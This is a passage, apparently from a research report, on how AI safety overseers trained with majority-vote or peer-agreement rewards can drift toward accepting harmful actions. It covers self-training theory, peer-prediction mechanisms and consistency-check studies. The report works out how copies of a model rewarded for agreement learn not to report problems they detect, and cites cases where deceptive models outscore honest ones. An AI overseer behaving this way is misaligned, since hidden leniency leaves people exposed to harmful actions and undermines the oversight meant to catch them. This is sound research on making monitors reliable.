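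A fixed reference model can therefore limit how far a lean grows, but only if β is large enough. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) sets β to 0.0001 when training with a related label-free reward. With majority voting, a β this small would let the lean grow so close to certainty that the limit would make no practical difference.

### Where repeated rounds lead

He et al. prove that, under two assumptions, the probability of the majority answer converges to 1. The first assumption is that the majority answer stays the same in every round. This is plausible with many samples, and in a check on four mathematics problems with 1,024 samples per round, the majority never changed. The second is that learning is effective, meaning that the probability of the majority answer rises every round. A probability that rises by ever smaller amounts can level off below 1, so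 the proof relies on a slightly stronger condition, that each round covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to that round's optimum.

The probability left on other answers eventually shrinks geometrically, by at least a fixed factor each round. If every step reaches its optimum, the factor is e^(−1/β), or 0.37 with β = 1. If each round covers only a tenth of the distance to that optimum, the factor is 0.94, and halving the remaining probability takes about 11 rounds.

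In the limit, the model always gives the original majority answer. The lines of reasoning that led to that answer keep their relative probabilities, and those that led to other answers disappear. Suppose an overseer accepts a file upload in 40% of samples because it thinks the user authorised it, accepts in another 20% because the file looks harmless, and rejects in the rest. After training, it would always accept, citing authorisation two thirds of the time and the harmless file one third of the time.

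Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a proposition they call "Model Collapse". They state that rewarding the majority answer drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, and that if this answer is wrong, the model earns the reward for a wrong answer. Their proof leaves out the KL penalty and treats the sampled majority as the model's most likely answer. It also shows only that the probability keeps rising. To show that it reaches 1, the proof needs an assumption like He and colleagues' minimum progress.

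### When an overseer becomes more lenient

Neither paper applies its result to overseers, so what follows is an extrapolation. Suppose each item behaves as the theorem describes, independently of the others. The overseer will end up always accepting the bad items it initially accepted in more than half of its samples, and always rejecting those it accepted in fewer than half. The false acceptance rate starts as the average acceptance probability over the bad items and ends as the share of bad items whose acceptance probability began above one half.

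The rate can move in either direction, as two sets of 100 bad items illustrate:

| Initial acceptance probabilities | False acceptance rate before | False acceptance rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 60 items at 0.6, 40 items at 0.1 | 40% | 60% |
| 40 items at 0.6, 60 items at 0.3 | 42% | 40% |

Let s be the share of bad items that the overseer initially accepts more often than not, r its average rejection rate on those items, and c its average acceptance rate on the other bad items. Training removes the remaining rejections from the first group and the remaining acceptances from the second, so

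change in false acceptance rate = s·r − (1 − s)·c.

The overseer becomes more lenient when s·r is greater than (1 − s)·c. In the table's top row, the change is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.20. In the bottom row, it is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.3 = −0.02.

The initial false acceptance rate limits the final rate but does not determine whether that rate rises or falls. Every bad item that ends up accepted started with an acceptance probability of at least one half, so the rate can at most double. By the same reasoning for rejections, a rate that starts at F cannot fall below 2F − 1. Most of the models that Jain and colleagues tested rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback on student programs. If those figures reflect the models' average probabilities, such a model would always accept at least half of the invalid feedback after majority training.

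A small lean matters most on items with inconclusive evidence. Suppose an overseer judges 100 bad items, accepting the 50 clearly bad ones with probability 0.05 and the 50 doubtful ones with probability 0.45. Its false acceptance rate is 25%, and training would reduce it to zero. If a slight permissive default raises the probability on the doubtful items to 0.55, the initial rate is only 30%, but training would raise it to 50%.

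Accuracy may not reveal the change. For example, the bad items from the table's top row might make up 2% of a larger set in which the overseer initially accepts each good item with 80% probability. If training raises acceptance of good items to 100% and of bad items from 40% to 60%, accuracy rises from 79.6% to 98.8%, while discrimination stays at 40 points.

### How a lean spreads between items

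In this calculation, the base rate has no effect on the false acceptance rate because each item changes independently. In a real overseer, all items share the same parameters, so training on one can change the verdict on another. For example, in He and colleagues' experiments, training a model on mathematics problems that it got wrong led it to solve two unseen problems.

An extreme case shows why the base rate can matter. Suppose training can change only one number, b, which shifts the log odds of "accept" by the same amount for every action. The overseer initially accepts each of 980 harmless actions with probability 0.8 and each of 20 harmful ones with probability 0.3. The majority verdict is correct for every action, so training on each action independently would produce an overseer that judges all 1,000 actions correctly.

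With the shared number b, training instead leads the overseer to accept everything. A small increase in b raises an acceptance probability a at a rate of a(1 − a). This raises the total reward on harmless actions at a rate of 980 × 0.16 ≈ 157 and lowers it on harmful ones at a rate of 20 × 0.21 ≈ 4, so training increases b. Once b has risen by 0.85, the overseer accepts harmless actions 90% of the time and harmful ones 50% of the time. Any further rise makes "accept" the majority verdict on harmful actions too, and from then on training on every item increases b. With 980 harmful and 20 harmless actions, the same process would make the overseer reject everything.

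This example violates the theorem's assumption that the majority stays the same. Real overseers have many parameters and can learn to treat actions differently, so they need not collapse this way. Still, the example shows that majority training could produce a constant verdict even when every initial majority is correct. Zhang and colleagues mention a similar failure in answer-generating models, where answering "0" to every mathematics problem would earn the full majority reward.

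Sharing parameters can also correct errors. Takahashi (2022), in *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers*, analyses a classifier that separates two overlapping clusters of points using one set of weights and one bias term. It first learns from labelled points, then repeatedly labels new batches and retrains on them. If the two classes are about equally common, it ends up almost as accurate as a classifier trained on true labels. Over many rounds, small updates on soft labels (probabilities instead of firm verdicts) average out much of the noise in the data. The classifier can therefore correct an initially wrong label, which is impossible in the independent-items calculation. Takahashi's derivation uses a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, though he also compares its predictions with numerical experiments.

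If one class is much rarer, self-training still improves on the initial classifier but falls well short of training on true labels. Takahashi attributes the gap to the weights growing too large relative to the bias term. This moves the boundary towards the midpoint between the clusters, where it would belong if both classes were equally common. If harm is the rare class, an overseer trained this way would reject too many harmless actions, so a shortage of harmful examples does not always lead to leniency. Takahashi nearly closes the gap by keeping the bias term at its initial value and moving gradually from soft to hard labels.

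### Narrow majorities and sampling noise

The theorem's stable majority also depends on taking enough samples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error for questions with two possible answers. The model's more probable answer may be wrong, or a finite sample may produce a majority for the less probable one. If V is the probability that the majority goes to the less probable answer, the vote is wrong with probability V when the more probable answer is right, and 1 − V when that answer is wrong. They show that V is at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²), where m is the number of samples and ρ is the probability that one sample is correct.

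If the overseer accepts a bad item with probability 0.6, a majority vote of five samples rejects it 32% of the time. With β = 1 and a completed step, one such vote lowers the acceptance probability from 0.60 to 0.36, which makes another "reject" majority likely. If every round uses five new samples and completes its step, the item has about a 73% chance of ending up always accepted and a 27% chance of ending up always rejected.

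With this kind of noise, the false acceptance rate would end at about 44% on average instead of 60% for the 100 bad items in the top row, and at about 35% instead of 40% for the 100 in the bottom row. Smaller steps would bring both rates closer to the noise-free figures, because no single vote would move the probability far.

Taking more samples makes the vote more stable, but when the overseer leans the wrong way, it also makes a wrong majority more likely. For the bad item at 0.6, the vote is "accept" 68% of the time with five samples and about 98% of the time with 101. The training method that Wang, Wang and colleagues propose updates the model more cautiously when a vote is close. This protects against chance flips but not against confident errors, which they conclude generally can't be identified without external supervision.

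## Theory: when raters rewarded for agreement stop reporting problems

A majority-vote reward makes a model agree with itself. When separate raters are rewarded for agreeing with each other, a rater who notices something wrong also has to guess whether the others noticed it. Economists study this problem as part of peer prediction, the design of payments for raters whose reports nobody can check. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) mentions product surveys, restaurant reviews and students who grade each other's work. The payments depend only on how one rater's reports compare with another's, and the designer tries to make honest reporting the most profitable choice.

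### Output agreement

The simplest scheme, output agreement, gives a rater a reward of 1 if its report on an item matches another rater's, and 0 otherwise. Honest reporting is an equilibrium if no rater can raise its expected reward by deviating while the others stay honest. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, call the necessary condition for this "strong diagonalization". With two verdicts, a rater who sees a problem must think it more likely than not that the other rater sees one too, and a rater who sees no problem must think it more likely than not that the other sees none.

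Accepting everything is an equilibrium whether or not this condition holds. If the other rater accepts every item, accepting always earns 1 and flagging always earns 0. Flagging everything is an equilibrium for the same reason. Both equilibria are uninformative, meaning that raters agree by ignoring what they observe, and both give the maximum reward. Shnayder and colleagues cite an earlier result that when two raters give yes-or-no reports on a single item, any scheme that uses only those reports and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium with a higher reward.

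### Why rare problems go unreported

An invented example shows how easily the condition fails. Two raters judge the same items, 10% of which are bad. Each sees a problem in 80% of the bad items and 10% of the good ones, and their errors are independent. The table gives the share of items in each combination.

| | Second rater sees a problem | Second rater sees none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater sees a problem | 0.073 | 0.097 | 0.17 |
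| First rater sees none | 0.097 | 0.733 | 0.83 |

If both raters report honestly, they agree on 80.6% of items. If both always accept, they agree on 100%. But honest reporting can break down without coordination. A rater who sees a problem expects an honest partner to flag the item with probability 0.073/0.17 = 0.43, so accepting has a 57% chance of a match. A rater who always accepts earns 0.83 per item against an honest partner, compared with 0.806 for honest reporting.

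Let b be the share of bad items. Both raters see a problem in 0.64b + 0.01(1 − b) of the items, and only the first sees one in 0.16b + 0.09(1 − b). Flagging a problem honestly earns more reward if the first quantity is larger, which simplifies to 0.48b > 0.08(1 − b), or b > 1/7. When fewer than one item in seven is bad, output agreement therefore rewards a rater for not reporting problems. When more than six in seven are bad, a rater who sees no problem does better by flagging anyway.

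More accurate raters can report honestly at lower base rates. The imperfect overseer in the first worked example catches 80% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, which puts its threshold at 8.6%, well above that example's base rate of 2%. At 2%, an overseer with the same catch rate could report honestly only if it flagged fewer than about 1% of harmless actions.

Some of this leniency would occur even with correct labels. Only 47% of the honest flags in the two-rater example are right (0.08/0.17), so a rater rewarded for accuracy would also accept everything. It would start flagging once more than one item in nine was bad, compared with one in seven under output agreement. The larger difference is that under output agreement, the evidence a rater needs before flagging depends on its partner. A rater who thinks an item is bad with probability p expects the partner to flag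 it with probability 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p), which exceeds one half only if p is above 0.57. If the partner becomes more lenient, the rater needs stronger evidence. Once the partner flags fewer than half of the bad items, a rater who is certain an item is bad still does better by accepting it.

Jain and colleagues tested lenient feedback validators. A rater rewarded for matching one of them would score higher by accepting feedback it had correctly identified as invalid, unless it could predict which cases the validator would reject.

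### How honest raters drift

Frongillo and colleagues show that output agreement is fragile even when the two verdicts are equally common. In their model, each rater observes a score, which is the sum of the item's quality and independent noise, both normally distributed. Raters report "high" if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.1, just above the average of zero. A rater with a score of 0.11 should report "high", but the partner's score exceeds the threshold with a probability of only 0.48, so "low" is more likely to match the partner's report. As raters near the threshold switch to "low", the threshold rises to perhaps 0.13, then 0.16, until everyone reports "low".

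If the score measures how suspicious an action looks, any threshold that flags fewer than half of the actions drifts towards accepting all of them, and any threshold that flags more than half drifts towards flagging all of them. A threshold of exactly zero is an equilibrium, but any small error starts the drift. Developers who expect few harmful actions would start with a threshold that flags fewer than half, which drifts towards leniency.

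A population of raters can drift in the same way. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes (2016), in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, simulated a population in which a strategy spreads when it earns more than average. One of their settings uses the same raters as the example above, but with half of the items bad. Under output agreement, everyone could end up giving the same report even when at least half of the population started out honest. The payoffs imply that if the remaining raters always accept, honest reporting survives only if more than 69% of the population starts out honest. If 10% of the items are bad, no starting share of honest raters is large enough.

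People behaved similarly in one large experiment. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) recruited over 3,000 online workers for games in which each player privately received one of two kinds of candy and then claimed to have one kind or the other. Under one example payment rule, a group that always claimed the same candy earned $1.20 or $1.50 per player, compared with $0.91 for honesty. When such uninformative equilibria paid more than honesty, most players coordinated on one. Payment rules that removed these equilibria or made them less profitable stopped the coordination but did not restore honesty. Without peer prediction, most players were consistently honest.

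The instructions presented false claims as acceptable, which may have encouraged participants to make them. Another experiment from 2014 found no such coordination, and Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes suggest that coordinating was harder there because participants had many possible reports to choose from. An overseer that can only accept or reject has just two possible reports, so it is closer to the candy game.

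### Subtracting agreement by chance

The main repair compares agreement on the same item with agreement on unrelated items. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013) introduced it for yes-or-no reports, and Shnayder and colleagues generalised it as correlated agreement. It works as follows:

1. Two raters judge several items, without knowing how the scheme will use each one.
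2. The scheme picks an item that both judged and pays each rater 1 if their reports match.
3. It then picks one other item from each rater and subtracts 1 if the reports on these two different items match.

In the example, honest raters match on 0.17² + 0.83² = 71.8% of unrelated pairs, so their expected payment is 0.806 − 0.718 = 0.088. Raters who always accept match on every pair, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. Against an honest partner, a rater who always accepts earns 0.83 − 0.83 = 0. Flagging is now the right choice for a rater who sees a problem, because seeing one raises the chance that the partner will flag from 0.17 to 0.43.

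*Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) describes a scheme that gives larger rewards for matches on rare reports. If a fraction R of all reports are flags, a rater whose flag matches a peer's earns 1/R, and one whose acceptance matches earns 1/(1 − R). Suppose R = 0.17 and a rater who sees a problem believes a peer will flag it with probability 0.43. The rater then expects 0.43/0.17 = 2.53 from flagging and 0.57/0.83 = 0.69 from accepting. The scheme requires only that an observation raise the rater's probability that a peer observed the same thing by a larger factor than it raises the probability of any other observation. In the paper's example, a dissatisfied customer who still believes that most customers are satisfied would hide the complaint under output agreement but report it under the peer truth serum.

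Both schemes are closely related to Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of how far two raters agree beyond chance. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by 1 minus the chance agreement. In this example, kappa is 0.088/0.282 = 0.31. Correlated agreement uses the numerator as the reward. With two verdicts and raters who flag equally often, the average peer truth serum reward for honest raters is exactly 1 plus kappa. If both raters always accept, kappa is 0/0, so a developer who used it as a reward would have to choose a value for that case, and choosing 1 would bring back the original problem.

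The next table compares expected payments per item, with the peer truth serum's frequencies fixed at 17% flags and 83% acceptances.

| Behaviour | Output agreement | Correlated agreement | Peer truth serum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.806 | 0.088 | 1.31 |
| One honest, one always accepts | 0.83 | 0 | 1 |
| Both always accept | 1 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Both always flag | 1 | 0 | 5.88 |
| Both flag by an irrelevant feature that half the items have | 1 | 0.5 | 3.54 |

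With fixed frequencies, flagging everything is the most profitable form of collusion in the table under the peer truth serum, so the mechanism would fail by making raters too strict. Faltings and colleagues update the frequencies as reports arrive, which would lower the payment for flagging everything towards 1.

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) identifies another weakness: honesty earns the most on average under the scheme, but a rater who always flags is more likely than an honest one to get the highest payment on an item (17% against 7.3% in the paper's example). This could matter if developers train only on the highest-paid samples. The paper's alternative, enforced agreement, fixes the number of flags in advance. If a rater accepts too many items, it changes randomly chosen acceptances to flags until that number is met. Like the balance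 term discussed earlier, it prevents constant verdicts by imposing a verdict frequency from outside.

### What chance correction misses

For equally accurate raters with independent errors, correlated agreement gives a reward of 2b(1 − b)J², where J is discrimination. In the example, J is 0.7 and the reward is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.49 = 0.088. The scheme therefore rewards discrimination, which is what a developer wants, but only while the raters' errors stay independent.

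If both raters missed the same fifth of the bad items and flagged the same tenth of the good ones, kappa would rise from 0.31 to 1, but the false acceptance rate would stay at 20%. The table's last row shows a worse case, in which raters who flag an action because it contains a shell script earn over five times as much as honest raters under correlated agreement, although their verdicts may be unrelated to harm. Shnayder and colleagues discuss a proposal to check a random fraction of reports against the truth, which would add a standard outside the raters' agreement.

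Because J is squared in the formula, raters who reverse every verdict get the same reward as honest ones. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that no scheme in a large class can reward honesty strictly more than such relabelling. A developer who knows that bad items are in the minority can usually tell honest verdicts from reversed ones.

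Correlated agreement can also make raters too strict. In the example, raters do better by flagging any item they think is more likely to be bad than the average item, that is, more than 10% likely. In Frongillo and colleagues' normally distributed model, the correction makes the threshold of zero stable, and every other finite threshold drifts towards it. Raters then flag half of the items whether or not the designer wants them to.

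When verdicts are graded, raters can gain by merging neighbouring grades. Simple matching with a chance correction prevents this only if seeing one grade makes every other grade less likely. Shnayder and colleagues checked 325,523 peer assessments from online courses and found that this condition held for about a third of the questions with three grades and for none of those with more. Correlated agreement handles cases where the condition fails by also rewarding pairs of different grades that tend to occur together, but *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains that the designer must know which pairs these are.

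*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) avoids the need for many similar items by paying each rater for moving a shared forecast closer to that of a later rater, who has seen all the earlier forecasts and has additional evidence. Uninformative equilibria still exist but pay zero. The proof again requires independent errors, and it also assumes that all raters start from the same beliefs.

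### Whether learning raters become honest

An equilibrium guarantee doesn't show that raters will reach the honest equilibrium. In the simulations by Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes, the chance correction for yes-or-no reports led raters to honesty from every starting mixture of honest and constant strategies, as long as their observations were correlated.

Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, studied two raters who learn from their rewards over a sequence of items. They first show that each rater can do as well, in the long run, as the best fixed strategy would have done, even if both follow a prearranged sequence of verdicts that ignores the items.

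For a narrower family of learning rules, which choose strategies according to the rewards each has accumulated, they prove that correlated agreement leads both raters either to honesty or to reversing every report. Always giving the same verdict can never earn a total reward above 1, however many items the raters judge, while the total for honesty can keep growing. The theorem assumes that each kind of agreement is more common than each kind of disagreement. The two-rater example violates this assumption because joint flags (0.073) are rarer than either disagreement (0.097). The assumption would hold there only if more than one item in seven were bad. Learning may still succeed below that threshold, as it did in the population model, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

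### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to models that answer questions. One model's answer (the source) earns a reward if it helps a third model, the expert, predict another model's answer (the target). The reward is log P(target answer | source answer) − log P(target answer), so a source answer that carries no information about the target earns nothing. Qiu, Carroll and Allen first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge recovered less.

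The method's results depend on the choice of expert. In a separate test, the correlation between scores and correct answers was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Qiu, Carroll and Allen suggest that a weak expert relies more on the source's answer, so a misleading answer is penalized more heavily. With one expert, deceptive models outscored honest ones once they made up at least half of a group of four, but a smaller expert largely avoided this. The researchers also acknowledge that their theorems do not cover collusion.

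The closest application to overseers is *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which rewards judges for their verdicts on another model's answers. It counts how often two judges give each combination of verdicts, arranges the counts in a two-by-two matrix and takes the determinant. With the proportions from the two-rater example in place of counts, the determinant is 0.073 × 0.733 − 0.097² = 0.044, half of the correlated-agreement payment. For constant verdicts, it is zero. Each reward is the product of the determinants from two separate sets of items, which keeps it from being negative on average.

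Three judges of about 7 billion parameters each reached a majority-vote accuracy of 87.0% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, compared with 78.0% for the best alternative. On MMLU, they reached 70.7%, compared with 60.0%. The method updates the judges' verdict probabilities, not their weights. The results do not include false acceptance rates.

The theory also leaves out much of the problem by assuming that the judges stay close to a truthful starting policy and that their errors are independent because the models run separately. But models that run separately can still share training data and blind spots.

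### Copies of one model trained by gradient descent

Two copies of one model that read the same item and answer immediately have no private evidence. Each copy's best estimate of the other's verdict is its own probability of flagging that item, so rewarding agreement pushes the verdict on each item towards the one the model initially gave more often, as in the previous section. The two-rater problem arises again if the copies reason separately before answering and only sometimes notice a flaw.

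Suppose the copies notice problems as often as the raters in the example, and training can change only q, the probability that a copy flags an item after noticing a problem. Their agreement rate is

1 − 0.34q + 0.146q².

This value is 0.806 at q = 1 and rises steadily to 1 as q falls to 0, so gradient training would teach the model not to report the problems it detects. If every bad item had an 80% chance of being flagged and every good item a 10% chance, training each verdict separately would instead remove the errors, as with the independent items in the previous section.

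Shared weights also make an equilibrium guarantee less useful. The guarantee covers one rater who deviates while the rest stay honest, but a gradient update changes every copy at once, so the copies can move together without communicating. Suppose half of the items are bad and every copy reports a fraction q of the problems it notices. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and the agreement rate is 1 − 0.9q + 0.65q², which is lowest at q = 0.69. A model that starts below q = 0.69 would still drift towards reporting no problems.

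Correlated agreement reverses this drift, because its expected reward in the original example is 0.088q², which rises with q. But the slope is 0.176q, so a model that has almost stopped flagging gets almost no push to start again. The reward also shrinks when bad items are rare. At a base rate of 2%, the average reward for full honesty is only 0.019 per item, while individual rewards range from −1 to 1, so training would need many samples to detect the benefit of honesty. Copies also start with the same blind spots, and correlated agreement rewards a shared mistake as much as a shared correct verdict.

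## Tests of existing systems: what consistency checks catch and miss

How often real systems agree on wrong answers is an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from consistency tests.

### Contradictions in chess, forecasting and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues proposed consistency checks for models that outperform people. Nobody can grade such a model's decisions individually, but an ordinary person can often see that two of them contradict each other. Their first example was Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine that rates each position from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win). Some changes should leave the rating the same, such as rotating a board that has no pawns, exchanging the two players' positions, or playing the only legal move.

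The chess engine Leela usually passed. Rotating or reflecting the board moved its rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 positions, but by more than 0.5 in only 0.09%. In one severe failure, from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, then put the chance at 0% once Black had played it. Giving the engine eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm that looked for contradictory positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling did. A low failure rate on random inputs is therefore weak evidence that a system will be consistent on inputs chosen to make it fail.

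The other two tasks were forecasting and bail decisions. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its negation summed to more than 20 points away from 100% on 10.9% of question pairs, compared with 52.6% for GPT-3.5. On a check based on Bayes' rule, which links conditional probabilities, GPT-4 had violations of similar size in 58.8% of cases. Both models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones do well on simple checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two of them, including the rule that bitcoin cannot be more likely to exceed $220,000 than to exceed $200,000.

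For the bail task, Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the criminal records of 1,560 suspects and ten altered versions of each record, some better and some worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail on the real record but granted it on a worse one. They attribute the low number to the simple inputs. With only a few features to consider, the model can follow a simple rule and be mostly consistent, whether or not the rule is legally sound.

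### Why a pass proves so little

Each of the 78 cases contains at least one wrong decision, whatever the right bail policy is. A judge that always grants bail, or always denies it, would have had no such cases, because a worse record could never improve its verdict. Both would therefore score better on the check than a model that reads the records and sometimes makes mistakes.

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) states this asymmetry formally. If two experts disagree on a test, they cannot both be fully correct, but if they agree completely, their scores could be anything. Suppose one overseer rejects 10 of 1,000 actions and another rejects 500. They must disagree on at least 490 actions, and one of them is wrong each time, so at least one overseer made 245 or more errors. If both overseers instead accept all 1,000 actions,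 each may have made anywhere from zero to 1,000 errors.

Corrada-Emmanuel uses this logic to build an alarm for panels of judges. The alarm goes off when no answer key would give every judge a chosen minimum accuracy on every label. It doesn't go off for two overseers that accept everything, because an answer key with no bad items would make both fully accurate. A developer who knows that at least one item is bad can rule out that key, and the alarm then goes off because both overseers have 0% accuracy on bad items. As with the balance term discussed earlier, the developer has to supply some information about the base rate.

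Using more kinds of check also helps. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, collected ten, including negation, paraphrase and several rules for combining events. They point out that always forecasting 50% passes the checks for negation, paraphrase and expected evidence (the rule that a forecast must equal the weighted average of the forecasts one would make after learning the answer to a related question). Working through all ten conditions shows that it passes four more:

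| Forecast for every question | Checks failed |
|---|---|
| 0% | Negation |
| 50% | "P or Q" = P + "Q but not P"; both conditional-probability checks |
| 100% | Negation; "P or Q" = P + "Q but not P" |

No constant forecast passes all ten checks. The negation check requires the constant to be 50%, but the rule for "P or Q" requires it to equal twice itself, which is possible only if it is zero.

A forecaster can still pass every consistency check without looking at any evidence, by giving 0% to every event and 100% to its negation. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, describe a similar forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster is perfectly coherent no matter which events it is asked about. An overseer that is certain every action is harmless is coherent in the same way, so a permissive default can pass every check.

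### Consistency as a measure of accuracy

Among the forecasters that people actually build, consistency is informative about accuracy. Paleka and colleagues compared each forecaster's violations with its Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Violations of the simpler conditional-probability check had a correlation with the Brier score of 0.92 on questions from prediction platforms and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. The negation check did much worse, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36 on the same two sets of questions.

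The three checks that a constant 50% forecast fails seem more useful than the seven it passes. On the news questions, measured by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, the three had correlations of 0.63 to 0.75, while the seven ranged from −0.36 to 0.54. The pattern is less clear on the platform questions, where the "P or Q" check reached only 0.20. Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters and left out any that did worse than a constant 50%. They also note that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

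Andrews and Sarkar found a similar relationship in 15 models that forecast stock returns. They measured incoherence by the profit that a trader could guarantee per dollar bet. This profit ranged from 0.2 to 19.9 cents across the models, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight language models as judges on LLMBar, a benchmark in which a judge picks the better of two answers. More accurate judges tended to change their verdicts less often when the answers swapped places (correlation −0.957). The weakest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32% of its verdicts, and the MiniMax models changed 12% to 15%.

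In other tests, the more stable judge is sometimes the less accurate one. *MCJudgeBench* measures how often a judge's verdict on a constraint varies over five runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most stable of the judges without reasoning, and its verdicts varied on 2.9% of constraints. With reasoning, they varied on 14.1%, but its macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts satisfied, partly satisfied and violated constraints equally, rose from 0.585 to 0.603. A developer who selected for stability would have kept the less accurate version. In many cases, changes to the prompt or the response corrected wrong verdicts about as often as they made correct verdicts wrong.

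### When a check becomes a target

A correlation across existing models may not hold once a developer optimises for consistency. Fluri and colleagues tried a mild form of such optimisation by instructing GPT-4 to write the opposite of each question and answer both together. Large violations of the negation check fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of pairs, but large violations of the paraphrase check rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and results on the Bayes' rule check did not improve significantly.

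Paleka and colleagues went further with a system called ArbitrageForecaster, built on GPT-4o-mini. It works as follows:

1. Given a question, it generates logically related ones, such as the question's negation.
2. It asks the underlying model for a forecast on each.
3. It finds the consistent set of forecasts that would earn the largest guaranteed profit against the originals, and returns the corrected forecast for the first question.

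For instance, if the model gives 50% to an event and 60% to its negation, the correction makes the two add up to 100%. Repeating the procedure on its own output made the forecasts steadily more consistent on the targeted check, but it did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on a consistency score could exploit it. They suggest having an adversary generate the checks that the model is most likely to fail.

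Training for accuracy seems to improve consistency. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models on about 52,000 questions drawn from the news, rewarding them based on what happened. Their 8-billion-parameter forecaster also did much better on the long-term consistency checks of Paleka and colleagues, although its reward did not include consistency. This would explain why consistency correlates with accuracy among existing models, but it does not make consistency a safe replacement for accuracy in training.

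*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using coherence as a training penalty, but only alongside other signals. The penalty is zero whenever some set of beliefs could explain a model's answers, and Andrews stresses that those beliefs could be terrible.

These optimisation experiments show that a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. None of them involves an overseer, so they don't show whether an overseer would become more lenient as it became more consistent.

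### How many errors survive a consistency filter

The correlations compare whole models, but a developer who filters individual verdicts needs to know how many of a single model's errors are consistent. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured this on four sets of financial questions, three from professional exams and one that requires calculations from company tables. Despite the title, the two models tested, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered the questions themselves rather than judging other answers.

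The researchers sampled 200 questions from each set and altered them in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing, reordering the options, adding irrelevant text or translating into another language. Each kind of alteration produced three variants. They then scored how far the model's answers agreed across the original and the variants, on a scale from 0 to 1, and called an item consistent if it scored at least 0.8. This gave 23,170 observations:

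| | Correct | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent (0.8 or above) | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent (below 0.8) | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Of all the errors, 60% were in the consistent group. In 77.7% of those, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant, so a majority vote would not have helped. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 helped little, reducing the share of observations that were consistent but wrong from 7.2% to 5.05%.

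The consistent group contained 60% of the errors but 90% of all observations, so errors were less common there than chance would predict. The odds of an error were about eight times as high in the inconsistent group, and keeping only consistent answers would have cut the error rate by a third. A developer who sent the inconsistent items to a human expert would have caught 40% of the errors, but would have missed the rest if they treated the consistent items as verified.

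The two models also tended to be wrong on the same items. On the 4,264 items that both had answered, independent errors would have produced about 45 shared mistakes. Both models were consistently wrong on 159 items, 3.5 times as many. This comparison probably understates the overlap, since the figure of 45 appears to cover errors of every kind, and the models shared 282 of those, about 6.3 times the expected number. Agreement between different model families is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

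The observations are not all independent. They come from about 800 questions, so one question that a model always gets wrong can count many times. The results also cover only finance, and they don't show whether an overseer's errors would be lenient or strict, because a wrong exam answer is neither.

### How rare violations inflate agreement

In *COMPORCA*, Glass and Miron (2026) ran a large test of an actual overseer. They used LongCat-2.0, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, to evaluate all 4.2 million examples in OpenOrca, a dataset for training models to follow instructions. In each of five passes through the dataset, the model judged whether each response delivered what the user had asked for. A "noncompliant" verdict covers both refusals and replies such as "the passage does not contain the answer".

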